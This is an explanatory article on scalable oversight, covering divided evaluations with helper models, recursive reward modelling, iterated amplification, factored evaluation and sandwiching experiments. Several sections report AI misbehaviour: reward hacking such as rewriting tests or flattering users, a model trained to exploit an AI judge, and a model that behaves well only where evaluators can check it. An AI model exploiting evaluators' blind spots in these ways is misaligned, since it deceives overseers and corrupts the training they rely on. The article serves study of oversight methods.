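# Splitting hard evaluations into parts judged by helper AI models

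## Why split an evaluation, and what are the steps?

Splitting an evaluation means dividing the assessment of an AI system's output (the artefact) into sub-evaluations, each covering one part or aspect of it. Helper AI models carry out the sub-evaluations and report to the judge, the person or model that combines their reports into a final verdict. The method suits artefacts that are too long or too technical for one reviewer to assess directly, such as a large codebase or a research paper with its own code and data.

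Sometimes people use a verdict only to decide whether to rely on the artefact. Developers also use verdicts to train the model that produced the artefact, and a judge's mistakes do more damage in training.

### How verdicts become training feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good human-written answers. They then show people two of the model's answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts an output's quality as a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model, now called the policy, so that its outputs score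 higher.

If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is usually 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the verdicts instead. This costs far less, and Liu and colleagues report that it can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. But the reward carries over the AI judge's blind spots, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out. Developers also mix the two sources. For example, xAI trained Grok 4.20 on both human and synthetic reward signals, according to the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026). In mathematics and programming, a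 program can often check the answer without a judge. But a test that confirms code returns the expected number does not establish whether that number is worth having.

### Why mistakes matter more in training

Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned rather than by doing the task better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from the model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Wang and colleagues list examples of reward hacking in language models: padding answers, agreeing with whatever the user believes, inventing reasoning, and rewriting software tests.

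The underlying problem is that training can amplify a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly passes one bad paper in a hundred may be tolerable for someone who needs verdicts on a random pile of papers. But training produces thousands of papers and makes whatever passes more common, so a rare kind of bad paper can become the usual kind. Liu and colleagues make this point in statistical terms, noting that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong exactly where optimisation concentrates. The policy's outputs also change during training, and may come to include kinds that were rare or absent in the data used to train the reward model.

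A model can learn to exploit an AI judge that is rarely wrong on its ordinary answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems in 36 runs, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They measured six of their seven judges on the model's ordinary answers and found balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 93% to 99%. The model still learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, all on hard problems. However, the researchers had taught the model beforehand to produce some worthless answers that fool judges, such as a lone bracket, and no exploitation appeared in the three runs without this preparation. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model produces an answer that a judge wrongly rewards, but gives little evidence of how often a model would produce one without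 being taught to.

Even without such planted flaws, optimising too hard for an imperfect score eventually lowers true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the safe amount of training to the amount of feedback. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, further training brings no more gain and risks a loss. Squaring the number of comparisons, from a thousand to a million, raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

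Grading quality also matters to companies that train the largest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas where changes improved the model's alignment.

### When assessing is easier than producing

All of these methods rely on the hope that a judge can recognise good work without being able to do it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this for many tasks, though not all, and give an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Judging a bare yes-or-no answer is no easier than producing it, because the judge has to work out the answer itself. Judging usually becomes easier if the model must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation tends to take less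 work than finding one.

People also can't assess some artefacts well even with the answer in front of them. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, which is too technical, and a corporate computer network, which is too complex. Other actions take a long time to show their effects. Someone who introduces a new gene into an ecosystem may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea.

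Research is hard to evaluate because only some of it can be checked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies, human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on people's approval of such work, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers overlook.

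Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably assess unaided. Methods that split the evaluation are one family of proposed solutions. Practice may lag well behind the research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

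### The five steps

The methods differ a good deal in detail, but most of them fit one general procedure.

1. **Choose the sub-evaluations.** Someone, usually the judge, decides which parts and aspects need separate attention. This division is the decomposition. Leike and colleagues warn that it has to be exhaustive, because training can push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction.
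2. **Delegate them.** Each helper receives a question and the material it needs to answer it. Delegation is worthwhile, Bowkis and colleagues argue, as long as each question is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They regard it as an open question how far this holds for research on AI alignment.
3. **Check the reports.** Helpers make mistakes too. The judge can open the file that a helper cites, or ask another helper to repeat the work.
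4. **Aggregate.** An aggregation rule turns the results into one verdict or score. It might be an average, or a requirement that every part passes. Helpers built on the same model can share a blind spot, so five reports that agree may amount to little more evidence than one.
5. **Return feedback.** The verdict goes back to the policy as a reward, or into the training data of a reward model.

Methods differ largely in which step gets the most effort. A rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks separately, fixes the sub-evaluations in advance. In recursive reward modelling, developers use reward models to train the helpers. In debate, two models argue opposing sides, and their dispute leads the judge to the part that needs checking.

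Splitting an evaluation is different from splitting a task, and either can be done without the other. Ten agents can write the sections of a paper in parallel for one judge to read as a whole, or one model can write a paper that ten helpers assess. The parts of a split task have to fit together into something that works, while a split evaluation only has to produce findings about something that already exists. In an example from Leike and colleagues, helpers assess a fantasy novel by summarising the plot and checking the grammar, without having to write a novel themselves.

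### An invented example

Suppose developers ask a policy to find out whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments at medical clinics. The policy receives records of 120,000 appointments, and the clinics sent reminders for a randomly chosen half of them. It delivers a 40-page paper, 6,000 lines of analysis code and the data. The main result is that patients missed 12.0% of appointments without a reminder and 9.0% with one. The judge is a person who has one day to evaluate the work and no training in medical statistics. This example and all its numbers are made up.

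The judge chooses five sub-evaluations. They resemble the list that Leike and colleagues suggest for research written by AI, which covers the correctness of the experiments, the clarity and novelty of the paper, and whether it reflects the results accurately. Five helpers receive the assignments and send back these reports:

| Helper | Assignment | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run the code on the raw data and compare the output with the paper | Pass. All numbers match. The code deletes 1,800 rows with a blank outcome, 1.5% of the data. |
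| Data | Compare the data with their documentation | Pass. No duplicates. There are 1,800 blank outcomes, all in the reminder group. According to the documentation, a blank means that the patient did not come. |
| Statistics | Decide whether the tests suit the study and support the result | Pass. The tests are suitable, and a gap of three percentage points is far too large to be chance. |
| Literature | Search for earlier studies and assess novelty | Pass. The paper cites the main earlier studies fairly. No earlier study is this large. |
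| Claims | Compare the abstract and conclusions with the results | Fail. The abstract promises a benefit at every age, but the results show none for patients over 80. |

The judge reads the reports and notices the number 1,800 in two of them. The code helper passed the deletion because analysts often remove incomplete rows. The data helper passed the blanks because they match the documentation. Together, the two findings mean that the code removed 1,800 missed appointments, all from the reminder group, which was supposed to miss fewer. The judge opens the documentation to confirm what a blank means, then asks the code helper to repeat the analysis with blanks counted as missed. The original analysis had 5,238 missed appointments out of 58,200 in the reminder group. The corrected figure is 7,038 out of 60,000, or 11.7%. Chance could easily produce the difference between that and the 12.0%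 missed without a reminder.

The verdict now depends on the aggregation rule. Four of the five helpers reported a pass, so a simple count would give the paper 80%. The judge instead applies the rule that a fault which overturns the main result decides the verdict, so it rejects the paper. The policy receives a low reward, perhaps with comments for a revision. With the simple count, training would have rewarded the deletion and made the policy more likely to repeat it.

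### Testing the procedure against experts

The right verdict is known in the invented case but often not in real ones, which makes it hard to test whether an oversight method helps. Sandwiching, a test design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks where a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts supervise the model without help from experts, who join only at the end to assess how well the non-experts did. In the clinic example, medical statisticians would review the paper independently and compare their verdict with the judge's.

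In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without help from a chat assistant they knew was unreliable. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story.

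| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Some participants devised a small decomposition themselves, asking about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies.

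The gains looked encouraging, but the test was easier than real supervision. It used existing answer keys in place of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. On each task, the researchers also left out one of the five participants, who had scored far above the others without help. Participants sometimes accepted the model's confident false claims.

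The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts who direct a model in software development. The optimistic reading of the 2022 results, however, is now in doubt. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, which will happen less often as models improve. In two new studies of simple forms of assistance, Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit. In one of them, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.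 The researchers therefore recommend testing whether an oversight method does better than simply deferring to the model. Any scheme that uses helpers should have to pass the same test.

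## How does recursive reward modelling train the helpers?

In the clinic example, the five helpers could already check code, data and statistics. To train such helpers, developers have to judge their reports so that they can reward the good ones, and this may also be hard. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts with helpers whose work a person can judge unaided, then uses them to judge harder work. Their paper sets out a research direction and reports no experiment with the recursion itself.

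### The procedure

1. Developers train an agent, A1, by ordinary RLHF on a task simple enough for the user to judge directly.
2. A second agent, A2, attempts a harder task. A1 helps the user evaluate the results, for example by summarising data or solving a small problem that the user has carved off. The user's verdicts train a new reward model, which supplies A2's rewards.
3. A2 helps the user evaluate A3, and so on. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k).

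The user still gives the verdicts at every level, but the agents do a growing share of the work needed to reach them. Developers could also train all the agents together, or use copies of one model in the different roles.

A helper learns a different task from the agent it helps to assess, so it is not just a weaker version of that agent. In the fantasy-novel example, the agent A(k) writes the novel. The helper summarises the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Leike and colleagues call these tasks simpler because each concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing far less text. Most educated people could do them, while few could write a good novel.

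However, a narrow task can still be hard to check. For example, a user who doesn't know the novel cannot tell whether a one-page plot summary is faithful. The user could train the helper on short stories and hope that the skill carries over, or use more helpers to check the summary chapter by chapter.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), a talk about software, sorted tasks into levels by how much help the user needs to evaluate them. Users can reliably evaluate level-one tasks alone. For level-two tasks, they need a helper trained only on level-one tasks. Evaluating a large codebase might be a level-two task, because the user could not find all the bugs alone but can confirm a bug once a helper points to the line and the input that triggers it. Some bugs take a complicated test case to demonstrate. If the user needs another helper to check the test case, evaluating the codebase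 becomes a level-three task.

### Can people's intentions be learned, and is evaluating easier?

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning handles other concepts well even when nobody can define them exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike adds that language models already contain a lot of knowledge about human preferences. It is encouraging that OpenAI needed only about 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions, although what people approve of is not always what they want.

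The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Bare yes-or-no answers are an exception, but asking for an explanation usually makes them easier to check. For example, a judge who is told only that 8,051 is not prime has to look for a divisor. If the answer includes the explanation "83 × 97", the judge can check it with one multiplication.

An explanation helps only if the model can give one that the judge can follow. No single divisor can show that a number *is* prime. For large numbers, computers use statistical tests, and Leike's essay argues that people can accept such a test as evidence once someone explains how it works. A model with a reliable intuition that it cannot justify is a harder case, because the judge would have to reject the model's work even when it was right, and use a slower method that people can check.

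Evaluating work can also be harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a scribbled signature is genuine. If a program might be malicious, evaluators cannot safely run it to test it, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could take less work than finding a hidden flaw.

For research, Leike points to the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks because conferences reject most submissions. Two committees that accepted papers at random would therefore also agree more than half the time. Committees can also agree on the wrong decision.

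### What if the decomposition leaves something out?

Even if each part is easy to evaluate, the user has to assess every aspect that matters. Suppose helpers check the novel's plot, characters, grammar and prose, but nobody checks whether it is original. The agent could raise all four scores by copying scenes from a good published novel. Training would then make copying more common, even though no helper made a mistake.

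Leike and colleagues suggest using the recursion for decomposing the evaluation too. Agent A2 proposes a decomposition, and agent A1 criticises it by naming aspects it omits. In the novel example, A1 might point out that no helper compares the text with published books. The user then only has to decide whether that aspect matters, which is easier than thinking of it. But if both agents overlook the same aspect, the user gets no warning.

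An alternative is to judge a decomposition by later results in the real world. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that split up their own tasks. One model learns to divide a task, solve the parts and evaluate them using rubrics that it writes itself. The rubrics are trained against verified outcomes, so training can favour a rubric that predicts success better over one that ignores something important. This method requires verifiable outcomes, which are scarce for the artefacts that people most need help evaluating.

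### The analogy with logic

Leike and colleagues compare their method to a series of increasingly complex logical statements. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent looks for an output the user will approve. This resembles the statement "there is an x such that P(x)", written ∃x P(x), where x is the output and P(x) means the output passes the user's evaluation.

With a helper, the statement becomes "there is an x such that for all y, P(x, y)" (∃x ∀y P(x, y)). Leike explained this in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a forum post about the proposal. One agent proposes a plan, x, and a helper replies with what it claims is the plan's worst flaw, y. The user decides whether y is a real flaw, how serious it is, and whether the plan passes despite it. If the plan passes, P(x, y) is true and the planner wins; otherwise, the helper wins.

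Suppose a clinic is choosing between two plans for sending reminders, and only three objections are possible. The details are invented.

| | Some phone numbers are out of date | Some patients do not read English | Messages reveal private details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Plan B | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A perfect helper raises the privacy objection to plan A, and the plan fails. No objection it could raise would defeat plan B. The user therefore examines one objection per plan instead of three, and would still examine only one if there were ten thousand. A plan that survives the worst objection survives all of them, which is where "for all y" comes from.

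If the user cannot tell whether y is a real flaw, another agent can offer a reply, z. The statement becomes "there is a plan such that for every claimed flaw there is a good reply", or ∃x ∀y ∃z P(x, y, z). Each further level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". Mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with a finite number of these switches, so Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

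Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) makes the analogy more precise. It proves that, if training produces optimal models, recursive reward modelling can reach at least PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes.

Trained models are not optimal, which limits what the analogy can establish. If the helper misses the objection about privacy, plan A passes, and training rewards the planner for similarly flawed plans. In the discussion under Vika's post, Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, called the analogy "loose" because nobody really gets the optimal action at each step. A commenter on Hubinger's proofs argued that if no physical machine can efficiently solve the hardest problems in these classes, none can follow the optimal strategies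 the proofs describe, so the proofs do not establish that a trained model is safe. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum. That seems right, but mostly for ruling methods out, since a method that failed even with perfect models would not be worth building. The formula also does not account for errors in the user's judgment P. A user who misunderstands a flaw the helper correctly identified will still pass a bad plan.

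### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a closely related method called iterated amplification. An expert, H, answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, X. The expert and the copies together can do better than one copy alone, and X learns to match their joint answers. Four processes run in parallel:

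1. H divides a question into subquestions. X answers them, and H combines the results into a final answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on these questions and final answers, so that it learns to answer directly.

At first X answers at random and can learn only what H can answer alone. Once X has learned some simple answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions. X then learns those answers, and the cycle repeats.

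The researchers tested this on five artificial problems. One was to find the distance between two points in a network. Another was to find where a given item ends up after up to 63 applications of a permutation, a rule that rearranges 64 items. To find where an item ends up after twelve applications, H asks where it is after six, then asks where six more would take it from there. H can look up the result of a single application directly.

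X learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the problem.

These results show that the loop can work when someone supplies good decompositions. H was a hand-written program that could divide every question, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can do the same for interesting real tasks. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), people would have to be able to recognise the smaller components of a task and do very small pieces themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

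Leike and colleagues illustrate the difference between dividing a question and dividing an evaluation by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. In the question-answering form of iterated amplification, an expert might divide the question by asking for the country's population, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. The model then learns from the answers the expert reaches this way. In recursive reward modelling, the agent can estimate the number by any method, and helpers then assess the result, perhaps by checking the population figure or looking for pineapples that the estimate leaves out.

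Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are harder to tell apart when the question is itself an evaluation. Christiano and colleagues describe how copies of the model being trained could compare two designs for a public transport system by estimating costs, forecasting use and looking for risks. The training would still differ. In their experiments the model imitates the combined answer, while an agent in recursive reward modelling looks for whatever output earns the highest reward. That agent can find solutions no expert would have thought of, but it can also exploit mistakes in the evaluation. Leike and colleagues classify their method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. They expect imitation of expert reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust but possibly less competitive.

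### The induction argument and its missing premise

Leike and colleagues outline an argument that every agent in the chain would be aligned, meaning that it acts as the user intends. The argument resembles mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for 1 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. In their argument, A1 is aligned because the user can judge its work directly. If A(k−1) is aligned, the user can judge A(k) well enough with A(k−1)'s help for A(k) to be aligned too.

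In the discussion under Vika's post, the commenter Wei Dai questioned the starting point, objecting that human judgment may be reliable only in familiar conditions and that a capable AI could change those conditions quickly. Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the scope of the proposal.

The step from one agent to the next also needs more support. Proof by induction relies on a property that either holds or doesn't, but training makes an agent only approximately aligned. Leike and colleagues therefore make their conclusion conditional on the accumulated error being bounded, and leave open whether it is.

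A simple model shows what such a bound would require. Suppose agent A(k) has error rate e(k) = b + c × e(k−1), where b is the new error at each level and c is how strongly the helper's error affects the next agent. If b and the first agent's error are both 1% and c is 0.5, the error never exceeds 2%, however long the chain is. If c is 2, the error rises from 1% to 3%, 7%, 15% and then 31% for the fifth agent. To rely on the induction argument, we need a reason to believe that c is below 1.

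Leike and colleagues suggest ways to reduce errors, such as using several agents instead of one or training agents to look for mistakes. But there are also reasons to expect errors to grow. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI, gives the example of a helper that tends to flatter the user and so helps to train a worse agent at the next level. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a chain in which trusted systems oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted systems. For an overall gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, it calculates a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. These chances fall further for stronger systems.

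It is easier to bound the error in accepting one answer from a model than the error that builds up when each agent helps to train the next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol that limits only the first kind of error. In a conversation with a model, a person accepts its answer only on the basis of checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim.

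An average error rate may also hide the most serious failures. Leike worries that a model could recognise which tasks are too hard for its evaluators and behave well only on the others. It would then pass every check at the lower levels and be trusted to help with the tasks on which it is least reliable. As a precaution, Leike proposes that evaluators check some of the helper's own work at random, using further helpers. They would still need to know which of those helpers to trust, which Leike calls a core open problem.

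In his 2022 essay, Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling will not scale indefinitely and now aims only to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. If two or three levels are enough for that, developers need to control the error only over those levels, and c could even be somewhat above 1.

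## Can a whole be judged by helpers who each see only a part?

In the novel example, a helper that reports on the plot still has to read the whole book. A more radical proposal gives each helper only a small piece of the artefact and a few minutes to judge it. If this worked, developers could evaluate even an enormous artefact by adding more helpers.

### Factored cognition and HCH

The proposal relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people or models can do sophisticated thinking by dividing it into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought, a nonprofit research group, ran experiments to test it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes to work on a problem and can delegate to 100 assistants. The assistants are equally capable and also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each assistant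 also has 100 assistants, the group grows to 10,101 people, who can do about 2,500 hours of work between them, yet none sees more than a person can take in during 15 minutes.

In Paul Christiano's idealised version, a human answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what the same human would answer with access to the same machine. In effect, the human consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on forever. Christiano calls this HCH, short for *Humans Consulting HCH*. Nobody could build the infinite tree, but iterated amplification is one way to approximate it. Christiano uses HCH to define what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, calling it "our best precisely specified model" of that but also "a pretty problematic model".

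Factored evaluation applies the same idea to judging. Each helper assesses one small step without seeing the other steps, and a rule combines their assessments. In the clinic example, the judge read all five reports and noticed the same number in two of them. In the strictest form of factored evaluation, nobody reads all the reports, so nobody could notice the repeated number.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

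Ought first asked people to solve problems in small pieces, then switched in 2019 to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge claims about film reviews they had not read. The helpers were all people, not AI models.

1. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
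2. The same expert built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, out of subclaims and short quotes from the review.
3. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the argument.
4. Each participant judged a step without seeing the rest of the argument. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely it was.
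5. At least four participants judged each step. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the method rejected the claim.

Ought calls this a "weakest-link" rule. It suits arguments because a single bad step is enough to break an argument. For comparison, other participants saw either the claim alone or the claim with quotes but no subclaims.

| What the participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
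|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method rarely accepted a false claim, which was Ought's priority, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been correct about half the time, so 69% accuracy is a modest improvement.

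Even that figure is probably too high, because Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data. The best rule for the full trees relied almost entirely on the most sceptical participant, and passed a step if that person thought it at least 23% likely. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy falls to 55%. The choice of rule matters so much because participants disagreed widely about the same step. Ought concluded that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle in this form. The experiment also doesn't show that subclaims help, because the difference between the last two rows is small and some participants in the last row had more text to read.

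Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotes supporting it described "rich kids" and "brats", which sound like teenagers to someone who sees only the quotes. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one of them has graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered across the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quote.

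In another case, participants wrongly accepted the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited because of its artistic treatment of history. The conclusion didn't follow from the subclaims, and the second expert couldn't show this by quoting the review. Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well as choose quotes, which might have solved this problem.

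True claims could also be hard to support, because a critic can spend a whole paragraph describing scenes in a way that makes admiration for the film obvious without writing a single sentence that would convince a reader on its own. Ought expected larger trees to capture more of this kind of evidence and hoped eventually to check claims about entire collections of books, but this experiment went no further than two levels.

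### Summarising a book from its summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a much larger tree to train a model at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. People cannot judge such summaries quickly because they have to read the novel first.

A simple program, not the language model, divided each book into roughly 200 passages of about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model, a version of GPT-3, summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries.

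To train the model, human raters compared pairs of summaries of the same text. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. At the bottom of the tree this was a passage from the book, and higher up it was a set of the model's own summaries. A rater could therefore judge a summary of the whole book without reading any of the book itself. Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Together they took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

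Raters saved effort by checking each summary only against its input, but this meant they could miss errors in that input. If a lower summary confused two characters, a higher summary that repeated the mistake was faithful to its input, so the rater had no reason to mark it down.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues therefore used people who had read the books. They chose 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some summaries written by people received the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. Summaries of full books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, as one would expect if errors build up from step to step. The errors affected the feedback as well, with raters agreeing less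 when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

Many of the final summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that Obama became president. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only a short passage, reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent such mistakes by also giving the model its summaries of earlier passages.

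A better summariser would not have solved every problem. Suppose two characters slowly come to resent each other, and the author shows this through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor to belong in a summary of its chapter, so every summariser is right to leave it out. The summary of the book then omits one of its main themes.

Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original text whenever the summaries were confusing. The summaries would then have helped raters read the book instead of replacing it. They decided against this partly because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so there is less need to split one up. But the problem remains for people who rely on summaries of something too long to read, such as a very large codebase.

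### Specialists who can only rule answers out

An evaluation can be divided by expertise without cutting up the text. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, starts from the fact that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be certain that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular but not know what it is. Yin and colleagues point out that they do not decompose the task. Each specialist considers the whole case but answers only for one field.

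The method works for multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that field is correct. A yes gives them the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. They can estimate how often a model is right from a large enough set of these ruled-out options.

Suppose a model diagnoses 400 patients, choosing among five diseases, and for each patient a specialist has ruled out one disease. The model chose the ruled-out disease for 30 patients, so those 30 diagnoses were wrong. Each patient has four wrong options and the specialist ruled out only one, so a wrong diagnosis has a one-in-four chance of being the one ruled out. The 30 known errors therefore suggest about 30 × 4 = 120 errors in total, which leaves about 280 correct diagnoses, or 70%.

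In general, if there are K options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

In the example, q is 370/400 = 0.925, and 4 × 0.925 − 3 = 0.70. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, as long as the researchers choose the specialists at random. If the specialists always ruled out the least plausible disease, the model would rarely choose it and would look far more accurate than it was.

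Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the correct one, so the estimate is noisier. Matching the precision of n correct answers requires n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options. In the example, that is about 5.3 times as many, or about 2,100 ruled-out diseases to match 400 correct diagnoses. The ratio rises when there are more options or the model is less accurate.

The method worked much better in some experiments than in others. On medical exam questions, estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the model's accuracy measured with all the correct answers. On a set of 496 Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among 16 industries and was usually wrong, the method estimated its accuracy at 11%, compared with 19% when measured with the correct answers. The standard deviation was about 16 percentage points, which made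 that estimate almost useless. Yin and colleagues recommend combining ruled-out options with whatever correct answers are available, which produced more stable estimates.

They also used the estimates as feedback for a program that searches for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat several designed by hand, although the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better.

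No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from answers they already had, so the results don't reflect the mistakes real specialists would make or the overlaps between their fields. The method measures a model's average accuracy but cannot establish whether any particular diagnosis is right. For open-ended work, someone would first have to turn the evaluation into a list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest doing this for software faults by asking the engineers responsible for each component to confirm that the fault is not in theirs. But sometimes the fault lies in how two components work together, in which case every engineer could truthfully rule out their own component.

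### Are some judgments impossible to divide?

Critics of factored cognition think many important problems are like that fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues this in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines a long series of workers who each get one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asks whether they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus.

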